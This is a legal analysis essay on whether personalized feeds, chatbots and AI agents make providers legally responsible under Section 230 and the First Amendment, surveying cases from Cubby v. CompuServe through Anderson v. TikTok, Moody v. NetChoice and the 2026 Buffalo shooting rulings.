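# Whether personalization makes an AI provider legally responsible for what its system says

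## Hosts, speakers and what it means to personalize

Personalization means using data about a person to choose or compose what that person receives. A video app personalizes when it picks clips for a particular viewer, and a chatbot does so when it uses a user's old messages to shape new advice. In the United States, legal responsibility for the result depends on an older distinction between a host, which stores or passes on other people's words, and a speaker, whom the law treats as the source of a statement and can hold liable for it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields hosts from a wide range of lawsuits, but it doesn't shield anyone from liability for their own statements. Judges and legislators now disagree about whether a company is a host or a speaker when its software picks or writes something different for each user.

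### Publishers, distributors and carriers

The words "publisher" and "speaker" in the statute come from defamation law, which deals with false statements that damage a reputation. At common law (the rules judges develop case by case), anyone who repeated a libel was as liable as the person who started it. Judges made exceptions for people who merely handled the material. Judge O'Scannlain (2009), in *Barnes v. Yahoo!, Inc.*, took three categories from a standard treatise. Primary publishers, such as newspapers, were strictly liable, meaning liable however careful they had been, though First Amendment rulings since the 1960s have softened that rule. Distributors, such as bookshops, were liable only if they knew or should have known that the material was defamatory. Suppliers of equipment and facilities were not considered publishers.

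According to *Lunney v. Prodigy*, a note in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, telephone and telegraph companies were not liable for a defamatory message unless they knew that the sender had no legal privilege to send it. New York's highest court applied the same protection to email in *Lunney v. Prodigy Servs. Co.* (1999), reasoning that nobody expects a carrier to supervise its subscribers' conversations.

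Online services did not fit neatly into these categories. In *Cubby v. CompuServe Inc*, District Judge Leisure (1991) considered a service that sold subscribers access to thousands of information sources. An outside firm ran CompuServe's Journalism Forum and had a contract with the publisher of Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcasting. The publisher uploaded each issue directly, and subscribers could read it immediately. A competing venture, Skuttlebut, sued over several items, including one that called it a "new start-up scam". CompuServe accepted for the purposes of its motion that the statements were defamatory, but argued that it was only a distributor.

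Leisure agreed. CompuServe could refuse to carry a publication, but once it carried one, it had no more control over the contents than a library or a newsstand. His reasoning was partly constitutional. In 1959 the Supreme Court had struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know the contents, because booksellers would then stock only what they had inspected. The plaintiffs had no evidence that CompuServe knew or had reason to know what Rumorville contained, so they lost.

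Prodigy, a competitor with at least two million subscribers, marketed itself differently, as a family service. In October 1994 an unidentified user of its "Money Talk" bulletin board accused Stratton Oakmont, a securities firm, and its president of criminal fraud. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, Justice Ain (1995) had to decide whether Prodigy was a publisher of those messages. Prodigy had issued content guidelines, ran software that screened postings for offensive language, and used "Board Leaders" who could delete a note and send its author an explanation. Prodigy answered that it received 60,000 messages a day and could not review them by hand. Its moderation was far from complete, according to a summary by Internet Library, but Ain held that the attempt, a "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control", was enough to make Prodigy a publisher.

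Ain saw no conflict with *Cubby* and wrote that bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookstores or libraries. He also dismissed the worry that other networks would stop moderating, reasoning that customers who wanted a cleaner service would presumably pay enough to cover the added risk. Congress did not share this guess about a very young market.

The ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests. As MediaLawLetter (1995) reported, a trial still had to establish whether the statements were false and whether Prodigy had been careless in spreading them. No trial followed. In late October 1995, Stratton Oakmont agreed to drop its $200 million suit and not to oppose Prodigy's attempt to have the ruling overturned, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995).

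### Section 230 and the Barnes test

Together, the two cases discouraged moderation, because a service that removed some messages risked liability for all the rest, while one that ignored everything did not. The committee report that accompanied the 1996 act named *Stratton Oakmont* as a decision Congress meant to overrule.

Subsection (c)(1), the operative provision, forbids courts to treat a company or person that runs or uses an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". Interactive computer services include suppliers of software that picks or digests content. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information online. Because of the words "in part", two parties can both be responsible for the same sentence, and a company that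 helped develop it cannot attribute it wholly to someone else. Subsection (c)(2) separately protects good-faith removal of objectionable material. The U.S. Congress excluded federal criminal law and intellectual property law from these protections.

Judges usually describe (c)(1) as an immunity, although the word does not appear in it. O'Scannlain preferred to work from the text and derived a test that federal courts in the western states still apply. A defendant has protection if:

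1. it provides or uses an interactive computer service;
2. the plaintiff's claim would treat it as a publisher or speaker;
3. the information at issue came from another information content provider.

In *Barnes*, Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend posted false profiles of her on Yahoo, with nude photographs and her work telephone number, and strange men began to turn up at her office. She wrote to Yahoo repeatedly and got no reply. Eventually a Yahoo director promised to have the profiles removed, but about two months later they were still online. Barnes sued for negligence, arguing that Yahoo had taken on a task and done it badly. O'Scannlain held that courts must look past a claim's label and ask whether the duty the defendant allegedly broke comes from its role as publisher. Taking down content is something publishers do, so the negligence claim failed. The claim based on Yahoo's promise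 survived, as the JOLT Digest, a Harvard law journal's online supplement, recorded, because that duty came from the promise rather than from Yahoo's role as publisher.

Barnes also argued that Congress had protected only primary publishers and had left the old distributor rule in place. That would have helped her, since Yahoo had known about the profiles for months. O'Scannlain refused to read the categories of defamation law into a statute that never mentions defamation. In the courts that follow this reading, a host therefore doesn't lose its protection just because it has been notified, whereas the European Union's exemption for hosts depends on what the host knows and how quickly it acts.

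### Material contribution

Most defendants can easily show that they run an interactive computer service. It is often harder to show that the information came from someone else, and the leading case on that point concerns a service that tailored its results.

Roommate.com matched people who had rooms with people who wanted them. Before using the site, each subscriber had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether children would live in the household, and choose preferences on the same points from drop-down menus. The site used the answers to filter searches and to choose which listings to email each subscriber. A man who said he was gay would not hear about a room whose owner accepted only straight men. Two fair housing groups sued under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids brokers to steer clients in this way.

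In *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC*, Chief Judge Kozinski (2008), writing for eight of eleven judges, held that a service develops content, and loses immunity for it, when it contributes materially to what makes the content allegedly unlawful. He rejected the broadest sense of "development" because it covers nearly everything a website does, including search, and would defeat the immunity. He also declined to limit the word to content that originates entirely with the site, because the statute's phrase "in part" would then mean nothing.

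The court applied that standard to each function of the site separately and found that Roommate was a content provider for some and only a host for others. Roommate had no immunity for the questions, which it wrote itself, or for the answers shown on profile pages, because it required subscribers to give them and limited their choices. It also had no immunity for its search and email systems, which it had built to hide listings according to those answers. But it kept its immunity for the "Additional Comments" box on the same profile pages, where subscribers wrote whatever they liked, even though some wrote that they wanted only white roommates.

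In Kozinski's examples, an ordinary search engine does not develop anything unlawful when a user types "white roommate", because it offers a neutral tool. A dating site can sort members by race or religion and keep its immunity for content such as a libel in a member's profile, because the sorting contributes nothing to its illegality. An editor can correct spelling or trim for length without losing immunity, but one who deletes the word "not" from "did not steal the artwork" makes an innocent message libelous and is responsible for it.

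Judge McKeown, dissenting with two colleagues, thought that the majority had condemned search itself, the central function of an interactive service. She also accused it of confusing immunity with liability, because it had found the criteria objectionable and reasoned backwards that the site had developed them. This second criticism has some merit. Under the material contribution test, a court has to know roughly what is illegal about the content before it can decide who contributed to the illegality, so it cannot fully separate the two questions. The majority dealt with this by resolving close cases in favor of immunity.

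The case supports arguments on both sides of the personalization question. Roommate used personal data to decide what each subscriber saw, and it lost protection for doing so. But the majority objected to the link between the site's chosen criteria and the alleged offense, not to tailoring itself. A site that let users set their own email filters would have stayed immune.

### How three kinds of system tailor their output

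A recommender system ranks items that already exist. It gathers candidates, such as recent videos, and uses a user's history to predict how likely that user is to like each one, comment on it or keep watching. It then multiplies each prediction by a weight the company has set, adds the results, and sorts the items by total score. Suppose a like is worth 1 point and a comment 5. A clip with a 30 percent chance of a like and a 2 percent chance of a comment scores 0.40. A more provocative clip, with a 10 percent chance of a like and an 8 percent chance of a comment, scores 0.50 and goes first. Strangers made both clips, the user's past behavior shaped the percentages, and the company chose to value comments five times as highly as likes.

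A ranking is not always personalized, since a list based only on overall clicks can be the same for every user. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), displaced Rohingya from Myanmar sued over the spread of hateful posts on Facebook and described a 2009 system that favored posts with high engagement. Judge Ryan Nelson, concurring separately, concluded that this algorithm "was not tailored to users". Judge Marsha Berzon, also concurring, read the complaint differently because it also alleged that Facebook recommended content to people according to interests they had already shown. Their disagreement over whether the feed was personalized suggests that a legal rule based on that term could be hard to apply.

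A chatbot generates an answer rather than ranking finished items, and the wording may never have existed before. The model receives text that typically contains the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the user's latest message. If the service has a memory feature, its software also inserts stored facts about the user or passages from earlier chats. The model computes a probability for each possible next word fragment, the software selects one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. A user who mentioned a nut allergy in March and asks for a dinner recipe in June can get a recipe without nuts. The tailoring comes from the text the service gives the model, and the underlying model may be identical for every customer.

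In *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring advises clients that generated summaries make the old distinction between hosts and speakers harder to apply, because a summary is new text derived from other people's posts. The firm tells companies to keep hosting separate from generating and to keep their tools neutral. That is sensible caution, but the text of Section 230 does not require neutrality. Courts introduced that condition in opinions such as *Roommates.com*.

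An agent carries out a task in a series of steps. Given the goal "find me a used bicycle under $300 and write to the seller", the model proposes a step, such as searching a marketplace. Ordinary software runs the search and returns the results to the model, which then proposes the next step, until the task is done or the user stops it. The agent may use stored data about the user's height or address to choose a bicycle. By the end, it has ranked other people's listings, written its own message and sent it to a stranger. With access to a payment card, it could also have bought the bicycle. The user supplied only the goal, and a mistake may harm someone else.

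### Immunity, protected speech and liability

Arguments about these systems often conflate three questions that courts decide separately. The first is whether Section 230 bars the claim. The second is whether the First Amendment, which limits what the government may forbid or penalize, protects the output. The third, on the merits, is whether the plaintiff can prove a legal wrong, such as defamation or negligence (a failure to take reasonable care).

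Speech can be constitutionally protected without being immune under Section 230, and a defendant without immunity is not automatically liable. A newspaper's own article, for example, is protected speech but has no immunity because the newspaper wrote it. The newspaper still pays damages only if the plaintiff proves the elements of libel, and the First Amendment makes some of those elements harder to prove.

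Nelson drew the same distinctions in the Rohingya case. He wrote the opinion that held Meta immune under existing precedent, but argued in his concurrence that the precedent gives Section 230 too broad a reach. He expected the plaintiffs to lose even without that precedent, because he doubted that Facebook is a "product" under California's product liability law. He also distinguished whether a feed counts as the platform's speech under the First Amendment from whether it counts as the platform's own content under Section 230, and noted that neither his court nor the Supreme Court has worked out how the two answers relate.

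Roommate's history is the best evidence that whether a site has immunity and whether it is liable are separate questions. In 2008 the court expressly left open whether the site had broken any housing law and whether the Constitution protected its questions. The trial judge then found violations and ordered the site to stop. On a further appeal, Kozinski (2012), in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommate.com, LLC*, held that the Fair Housing Act does not cover the choice of a roommate at all, partly because applying it there would intrude on the constitutional freedom to choose whom one lives with. Because people could lawfully discriminate in that choice, the site could lawfully help them do so.

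Immunity is still very valuable to a defendant, mainly because a court can often apply Section 230 at the start of a case, before the parties exchange evidence. Without immunity, Roommate took until 2012 to win a suit that began in 2003, and had to appeal an order to pay $494,714.40 of its opponents' legal fees.

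## The view that tailoring a feed is publishing other people's content

Companies that run personalized feeds argue that they do the same job as a newspaper editor, who decides which stories to run and which to put on the front page. A paper with regional editions sends different stories to different towns, and a feed does this for each viewer. The company's software chooses and orders the videos, but other people made them, and the company didn't alter them. The companies conclude that a lawsuit over the videos' effect on a viewer treats the company as the publisher of information provided by someone else, which Section 230 forbids.

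The statute's wording gives this argument some support. It protects suppliers of software that picks or digests content, so Congress evidently expected protected services to make selections. In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc*, a ruling on lawsuits over a mass shooting in Buffalo, New York, Presiding Justice Lindley (2025) reasoned that platforms carry too much material to display it without ranking it somehow, and that every ranking reflects a judgment about what a user may want to see first. Even a list with the newest posts on top is a ranking, so if ranking alone ended the immunity, almost no service would have it.

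The think tank TechFreedom, in *Section 230 Protects Platforms from Liability for Recommendation Algorithms*, extends the argument to features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. It describes these features as digital ways of making editorial choices and argues that a website shouldn't lose its immunity for becoming too effective at publishing.

### Force and Dyroff

Two federal appeals courts adopted the publishing view in the summer of 2019. In *Force v. Facebook*, victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their relatives sued under federal antiterrorism law. They alleged that Hamas had used Facebook to encourage attacks, and that Facebook's algorithms had shown the group's posts to the people most likely to welcome them. They argued that finding an audience for the posts was not publishing, even if hosting them was.

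The majority on the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighboring states, did not separate matching content with readers from publishing it. It reasoned that any decision about where to place an item connects it with some readers and not others, so matching has always been part of publishing, and a service that gets better at it is still a publisher. The majority also rejected the claim that Facebook had helped develop the posts. It held that "[m]erely arranging and displaying others' content" does not make a service a developer of that content, even if users never looked for it, and Lindley later relied on this passage.

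Chief Judge Katzmann dissented in part. He agreed that Facebook was immune for hosting Hamas's posts, but thought it was not immune for suggesting friends, groups and events. He compared Facebook to an acquaintance who reads everything a writer has published, then phones to recommend another author with similar interests. The acquaintance passes on her contact details and a link to her books, and later calls back with more names. People might call him a matchmaker, but they would hardly call him the publisher of her books. Katzmann thought Facebook was likewise "proactively creating networks of people", and that calling this publishing someone else's information "strains the English language".

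His analogy works best for friend suggestions, which recommend people. It is less convincing for a video feed, which recommends a video by showing it. Lindley used this difference to set the dissent aside in the Buffalo case, where the plaintiffs had not complained about friend suggestions.

In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, the link between a recommendation and a death was more direct. Experience Project was a website where anonymous users joined groups about things they had in common. Wesley Greer asked in a heroin-related group where he could buy the drug in Jacksonville, Florida. The site emailed him when another user, a dealer, replied. Greer bought heroin that contained fentanyl, and it killed him. His mother sued the site's operator, arguing among other things that it had mined users' posts to steer them toward particular groups.

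The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held the operator immune even though the site had used machine learning to recommend groups based on each user's posts and other attributes. In Nelson's later summary of the ruling, recommending content is "meant to facilitate the communication and content of others", and so counts as publishing rather than as the site's own message.

### What the Supreme Court decided in 2023

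The Supreme Court could have settled the question in two cases about Islamic State attacks. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the family of an American student killed in Paris in 2015 argued that Section 230 did not cover YouTube's recommendations of the group's videos. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, relatives of a man killed in a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub accused Twitter, Google and Facebook of aiding and abetting terrorism.

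The Court decided *Taamneh* on aiding and abetting, which requires conscious and culpable participation in someone else's wrong, and did not consider Section 230. Justice Thomas wrote for a unanimous Court that the plaintiffs had shown little more than the Islamic State's use of services open to almost everyone. He described the recommendation algorithms as part of the services' infrastructure, which matched any kind of content with users likely to view it. The Court then returned *Gonzalez* to the Ninth Circuit in a short unsigned opinion, declining to say how Section 230 applied because the complaint seemed to fail for the reasons given in *Taamneh*.

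Platforms can fairly cite Thomas's description as evidence that the justices thought such algorithms worked the same way regardless of subject matter. But it doesn't establish that recommending content is publishing it. Thomas was asking whether the companies were culpable, and a company can be blameless under antiterrorism law without being a publisher.

### Two mass shootings and a subway death

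*M.P. v. Meta* (2025) arose from a white supremacist's murder of nine Black people at a church in Charleston. The child of one victim sued Facebook, alleging that its algorithms had radicalized the killer by directing propaganda at him in pursuit of engagement and profit. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, compared Facebook's sorting of posts to a newspaper editor's choice of front-page articles and opinion pieces. It upheld the dismissal of the suit, although the plaintiff had pleaded it as a product-defect case.

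Comparing a tailored feed to a newspaper leaves out the fact that everyone who buys an edition gets the same front page. Meta has used the analogy to defend Instagram's design against a suit by Massachusetts. The state judge pushed back on it, according to Law360's *Meta's Newspaper Analogy Doesn't Sway Instagram Judge*.

A New York trial judge gave more weight to targeting. Zackery Nazario was 15 when he died in 2023 while riding on top of a subway train. In *Nazario v. ByteDance* (2025), his mother alleged that TikTok and Instagram had sent him videos of "subway surfing" that he had not searched for. Justice Paul Goetz allowed her main claims to proceed. He thought it plausible that the companies had gone beyond neutral assistance by identifying the users such videos would affect most.

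About a month later, Lindley's court reached the opposite result in the Buffalo case. In May 2022, a teenager killed ten people and wounded three at a supermarket in a mostly Black neighborhood. He believed in the Great Replacement, a conspiracy theory that white populations are being deliberately displaced. Survivors and relatives sued Meta, Google, Reddit and several other companies. They alleged that recommendation algorithms had fed him racist and violent material, and that the platforms' design had addicted him. They conceded that the material was constitutionally protected and that the companies weren't liable merely for carrying it, so their case depended on treating the platforms' design as separate from the posts.

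Lindley, writing for three of five judges, thought this separation was impossible. He wrote that the plaintiffs could not plausibly allege that the gunman would have murdered Black people if he had become addicted to cooking tutorials or cat videos. In his view, the harm depended on what other people had posted, whatever the design contributed. He also insisted on dismissal at the outset, because years of evidence-gathering and legal fees would defeat the purpose of the immunity. New York trial judges must generally follow an appellate ruling from another part of the state until their own appellate court rules on the issue, so his opinion carried more weight than Goetz's.

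In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Nguyen (2026) dismissed appeals in August 2026 that Meta had brought immediately after a trial judge refused it Section 230 protection on several claims. A company that loses the Section 230 argument early in the western states will therefore usually have to keep defending the case before it can appeal.

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit had treated TikTok's recommendations as its own speech. Lindley's main argument against this view was that if sorting turned strangers' posts into a platform's content, the platform would be liable for every libel it ranked, which would in effect bring back the 1995 Prodigy ruling that Congress set out to overrule. The law firm Cahill, in *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230...* (2025), placed his opinion among a growing number of rulings that conflict with *Anderson*.

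This is a serious objection, but Lindley overstated it when he wrote that immunity cannot cover some tort claims and not others if they rest on the same facts. Under the *Barnes* test, which he applied, immunity depends on the duty behind each claim. Barnes's own surviving claim rested on a promise and was not a tort, so it is not a direct counterexample, but it shows that the same events can give rise to both a publisher's duties and other duties.

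Lindley also argued that if a feed were the platform's own speech, the First Amendment would protect it, so the companies would win either way. He called this a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" proposition. Justice Nowak, dissenting with one colleague, answered that by this reasoning no company could be liable for failing to warn of a danger, since a warning is also speech.

Nowak also made the most direct argument against treating tailored feeds as publishing. A newspaper's editorial or a blogger's post is open to every reader. A feed sends some people puppy videos and others white nationalist material, and neither group knows what the other is seeing. He concluded that tailoring material to individuals in this way was not a traditional editorial decision. Regional newspapers are a partial counterexample, since publishers have long varied what they send to different readers. But a regional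 edition has thousands of readers, any of whom can notice what is in it and object.

### The majority in Doe v. Meta

The Ninth Circuit returned to the question in a suit by displaced Rohingya seeking at least $150 billion from Meta. Nelson illustrated their theory with a Facebook user in Myanmar who writes two posts, one sharing a recipe for fish curry and the other falsely claiming that Rohingya are conspiring to harm Buddhists. The second draws angry reactions and arguments, so Facebook shows it to more people, who react in turn. The user learns that hatred gets attention and writes more of it. The plaintiffs called the likes, comments and shares "social rewards" and described the arrangement as a defective product.

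Nelson applied the *Barnes* test. He concluded that, under circuit precedent, matching users with content was publishing even if they had not requested it, and that calling Facebook a product did not change that. He distinguished *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which the court had allowed a claim over a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. The danger in *Lemmon* came from Snap's own feature and did not depend on anyone's message. In the Rohingya case, the violence allegedly came from what people read in other users' posts, and even the "rewards" were other users' reactions.

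Nelson then asked whether Facebook had materially contributed to the posts. Facebook had given users something like a blank text box and had not told them what to write. The plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from others. Nelson reasoned that if the personalized system in *Dyroff* had not contributed to the unlawfulness of its users' posts, neither had Facebook's cruder system from 2009.

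The plaintiffs also complained that people in Myanmar could post in Burmese but report abuse only in English. Nelson treated this as a complaint about moderation, which is central to what Section 230 protects. In a footnote, he acknowledged a 2025 decision that let a claim about reporting tools go ahead, but he held that the Rohingya plaintiffs had forfeited the point by not pursuing it.

The ruling is good evidence of the law in the western states but much weaker evidence that the publishing view is right. The judges relied on *Dyroff* at each important step, and all three wrote or joined concurrences criticizing the court's precedents as too broad. A three-judge panel cannot override those precedents; only a larger panel of the same court, the Supreme Court or a new statute can.

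### Whether a tailored feed can be a neutral tool

Nelson's point about equal treatment comes from the idea of "neutral tools" in *Roommates.com*. A tool is neutral if people can use it for lawful or unlawful ends and the service does not push them toward the unlawful ones. The majority in *Force* applied the idea to algorithms. Facebook matched posts with users by the same factors whether the subject was soccer, Picasso or plumbers, and the plaintiffs had not shown that it favored terrorist material because of its subject.

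A feed can apply one rule to everyone and still give each person something different. Suppose a platform again scores a like at 1 point and a comment at 5. Ana watches baking videos and Ben watches extremist speeches.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking clip, for Ana | 40% | 5% | 0.65 |
| Extremist speech, for Ana | 1% | 1% | 0.06 |
| Baking clip, for Ben | 10% | 2% | 0.20 |
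| Extremist speech, for Ben | 20% | 10% | 0.70 |

Under this rule, Ana sees the cake and Ben sees the speech. The rule is neutral in the *Force* sense because it contains no preference for extremism, but Ben's feed is far from balanced.

*Roommates.com* suggests that running the same software for every user does not by itself preserve immunity. Roommate did this and still lost its immunity, because its software filtered listings by the characteristics that made the filtering allegedly illegal. A rule based on likes and comments is different. The number of comments on a libel doesn't affect whether it is false, so the rule adds nothing to what makes the libel unlawful. The neutral-tools argument therefore holds up well for claims like defamation, even when every feed is unique.

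This view is weaker when the alleged wrong is showing a particular item to a particular person. A subway-surfing clip may be harmless to a retired accountant and dangerous to a 15-year-old who copies stunts. If the law recognizes a duty not to send the clip to the 15-year-old, the company's choice of recipient is part of the wrong. Defenders of immunity reply, as Lindley did with his cat videos, that the clip still causes the harm. Both descriptions are accurate, so the outcome may depend on which duty a court thinks the plaintiff is enforcing. Lindley's warning about libel is also limited, because a court could allow a claim about the choice of recipient without making platforms liable for every false statement they rank.

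The publishing view may be stronger if it does not require a feed to be neutral. Newspaper editors are publishers even though they are not neutral. The majority in *Force* also said that Section 230 would let Facebook demote or block material it found objectionable. If immunity required neutrality, a company that adjusted its feed to demote terrorist videos would be more exposed to liability than one that ranked posts by engagement alone, much as Prodigy was more exposed than CompuServe.

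The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, proposes a narrower rule in *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). It argues that platforms should be immune for recommendations unless they contribute materially to the alleged illegality in some way beyond amplifying speech. Platforms would keep their protection for decisions inseparable from publication, but not for design or engineering decisions that cause harm. Courts would still have to decide which kind of decision each feature involves, and supporters of immunity could well disagree about autoplay, which TechFreedom counts as editorial.

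### New York's highest court

The state's Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal of the Buffalo case by four votes to three on November 23, 2026 (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, Associated Press). But it did not endorse Lindley's account of recommendation algorithms.

According to the law professor Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, the majority dismissed the claims against Meta, Google, YouTube and Reddit because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that the platforms' design caused the shooting. The gunman's actions were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain". Lindley had offered much the same reason as a fallback, for a claim based on addiction alone. The majority upheld the dismissal of the claims against Discord, Twitch, Amazon and 4chan under Section 230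 because the complaints never specified which of these defendants' features were addictive.

The plaintiffs themselves said that Discord, Twitch and 4chan do not use content-recommendation algorithms. The court therefore applied Section 230 to services the plaintiffs had not accused of tailoring a feed. It decided the claims against the major platforms that recommend content on other grounds.

Judge Halligan, whose vote was needed for the majority, wrote separately that the plaintiffs had properly alleged that the companies designed addictive products. New York precedent protects "traditional editorial functions", but she thought this test "does little to answer" whether modern platforms' conduct qualifies. The three dissenters would have let the case against the major recommenders continue. The majority limited its holding on causation to cases like this one, in which the allegedly addictive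 features harmed the gunman, who then harmed the plaintiffs. That holding would not apply to a user who sues over their own injury, and the state's highest court has not ruled that a tailored feed is publishing.

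## The view that tailoring a feed is the provider's own speech

The opposing view starts from the platforms' comparison of themselves to newspaper editors. An editor's layout of a front page expresses the paper's own judgment about what matters, even if freelancers wrote every story. If a feed resembles a front page, the company's selection of videos is also its own expression, and Section 230 does not protect it because the law covers only information that someone else provided. The leading ruling for this view is *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024), from the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware.

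### Anderson v. TikTok

Nylah Anderson was ten when TikTok showed her a "Blackout Challenge" video on her For You Page, the stream of videos the app offers without a search. The challenge videos encouraged viewers to choke themselves until they passed out and to film the attempt. Nylah tried it and died. Her mother, Tawainna Anderson, sued TikTok and its parent company for negligence and strict product liability, alleging that TikTok already knew its algorithm was sending the challenge to children and that several had died copying it. A trial judge dismissed the suit under Section 230.

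Judge Shwartz, writing for the appeals court, revived it. Her reasoning had three steps:

1. Section 230 protects a service from suits over someone else's expression, but not from suits over its own.
2. In the US Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), which came out eight weeks earlier, the justices had treated a platform's curated feed as the platform's own expression.
3. TikTok's algorithm curated Nylah's feed, so recommending the clip was TikTok's own expression, and her mother was suing over that recommendation.

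Shwartz limited the ruling to clips that TikTok promoted without being asked. If Nylah had found the clip by searching, she wrote, TikTok might have looked more like a repository of other people's videos. Claims that did not concern the algorithm went back to the trial judge. Anderson's lawyers had acknowledged that Section 230 might well protect TikTok for merely hosting the clips. Shwartz admitted that her conclusion might depart from *Force* and *Dyroff*, but noted that both came before *Moody*.

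TikTok conceded that the complaint described an algorithm "indistinguishable" from the ones in *Moody*, so Shwartz could assume that the feed was expressive. *Anderson* is therefore better authority on the legal consequences when a feed is the company's speech than on which personalized feeds are.

### What Moody decided

In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms moderate their users' posts. Texas's law barred platforms from removing, labeling or demoting a post because of its viewpoint. Trade associations asked the courts to strike down both laws in their entirety. The Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not examined the full range of services the laws might cover. But Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, explained why Texas's law would probably fail as applied to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage.

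Kagan relied on older cases about people who assemble other people's speech. The Court had let a newspaper refuse to print a politician's reply to its criticism, and let parade organizers turn away a group whose message they did not want to include. In each case the government's order would have changed the compiler's own product. She thought the two feeds were similar because, although strangers write the posts, "the larger offering is the platform's".

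She based this on the companies' written rules about what they won't carry or promote. In one quarter of 2021, Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech from its News Feed, and YouTube deleted more than 6 million videos in a quarter. It didn't matter that both companies let nearly everything else through, since the parade's organizers had also excluded very little.

In a footnote, Kagan declined to address feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online" and don't apply the company's own content standards. EFF, a digital rights group, therefore told readers that the Court had not decided whether the right to curate extends to personalization based only on users' behavior.

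Justice Thomas, who agreed only with the outcome, objected that the Court did not need to discuss the two feeds to reach it. If he is right, that discussion, on which *Anderson* depends completely, does not strictly bind lower courts, although few judges would ignore the reasoning of a majority of the justices.

### From protected speech to first-party content

Shwartz wrote that because curation is a platform's speech under the First Amendment, "it follows" that it is the platform's speech under Section 230. This inference is open to doubt because Kagan was deciding what a state may force a platform to carry. She did not interpret Section 230 or consider who "provided" a post under it.

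The Constitution also protects people who pass on words they did not write. In the 1959 case that *Cubby* relied on, the Supreme Court protected booksellers without treating them as if they had written the books they sold. Likewise, a company's choice about a video can be constitutionally protected even though the video is someone else's speech.

The structure of Section 230 supports the same conclusion. Subsection (c)(2) protects the removal of objectionable material, which Kagan called expressive, so Congress evidently meant some choices to have both statutory and First Amendment protection. Judge Matey, who wrote separately in *Anderson*, read the subsection differently. In his view, Congress used (c)(2) to list what a service may do on its own account without liability, and that list, which omits promotion, suggests that (c)(1) covers little beyond hosting.

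Matey also rejected the argument that Congress must have meant to protect selection because the statute's definitions mention software that organizes content. He replied that a definition confers no immunity. He read the definitions to mean only that a service doesn't become an information content provider just by organizing other people's material. This is a good answer to TikTok, but if arranging videos doesn't make TikTok a content provider, Shwartz needs some other reason to treat the arrangement as content that TikTok provided.

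The best available reason for this view is that there were two pieces of information: the clip, which a stranger made, and the recommendation, which TikTok made. Anderson described the second as a message telling users that the stream of videos "will be interesting to them". This reading partly answers Lindley's objection that platforms would become liable for every libel they rank. A person defamed in a post is complaining about the post, and "you may like this" is not defamatory. The plaintiff in Anderson, by contrast, was complaining that TikTok had recommended a dangerous clip to a ten-year-old.

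Even so, the recommendation was dangerous only because of what the clip showed. Shwartz did not apply the material contribution test, which would have required her to decide whether TikTok helped to make the clip harmful. She acknowledged in a footnote that TikTok's speech "captures certain third-party speech", but held that the speech was still TikTok's own.

### Whether a company can claim both protections

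Shwartz quoted Thomas's earlier criticism that platforms take full responsibility for their websites when this brings constitutional protection, but disclaim it when it could bring liability. This suggests a simple rule: a company can invoke the First Amendment if the feed is its own speech, or Section 230 if the feed is other people's speech, but not both.

Courts have not generally made companies choose between Section 230 immunity and First Amendment protection. Cahill reported that Lindley's majority in the Buffalo case held that recommendations were both immune publishing and protected editorial decisions. Goldman's *Social Media Services Aren’t Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting* likewise described the two as separate grounds that each defeated the claims. New York's highest court later upheld the dismissal without adopting that reasoning about algorithms. Meta still uses both defenses.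 According to MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026), it argued that each barred Nevada's attorney general from pursuing claims that Meta designed its services to addict young users, and in August 2026 it asked the Supreme Court to review a ruling that let those claims proceed.

These positions are consistent. A newspaper that prints a reader's letter expresses itself by choosing the letter, and it also publishes someone else's words. Congress could reasonably decide to protect online services in both roles. Thomas's complaint is stronger as an argument about fairness, since few other businesses have both protections, but that argument is for Congress to weigh.

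Making companies choose between Section 230 immunity and First Amendment protection might also help plaintiffs less than they expect. Shwartz did not consider whether the First Amendment barred Anderson's claims. She rejected TikTok's Section 230 defense by calling the recommendation TikTok's own speech, which is also the main premise of a First Amendment defense. TikTok would still have to show that the First Amendment defense applies to a negligence or product liability claim.

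### Feeds that mirror the user

Personalization makes a feed harder to describe as the company's speech than a front page. Justice Barrett, who joined Kagan's opinion in full, explained the problem in a concurrence. If a company's staff decide to remove posts that support a particular candidate and write software to find and delete them, the First Amendment protects that decision, even if no person reviews the individual deletions. Barrett thought the constitutional answer "might be different" if the software instead gave each user whatever it predicted that user would like. She was also unsure about a company that told an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and left the tool to determine what counted as hateful, because perhaps no person would have chosen which views to exclude.

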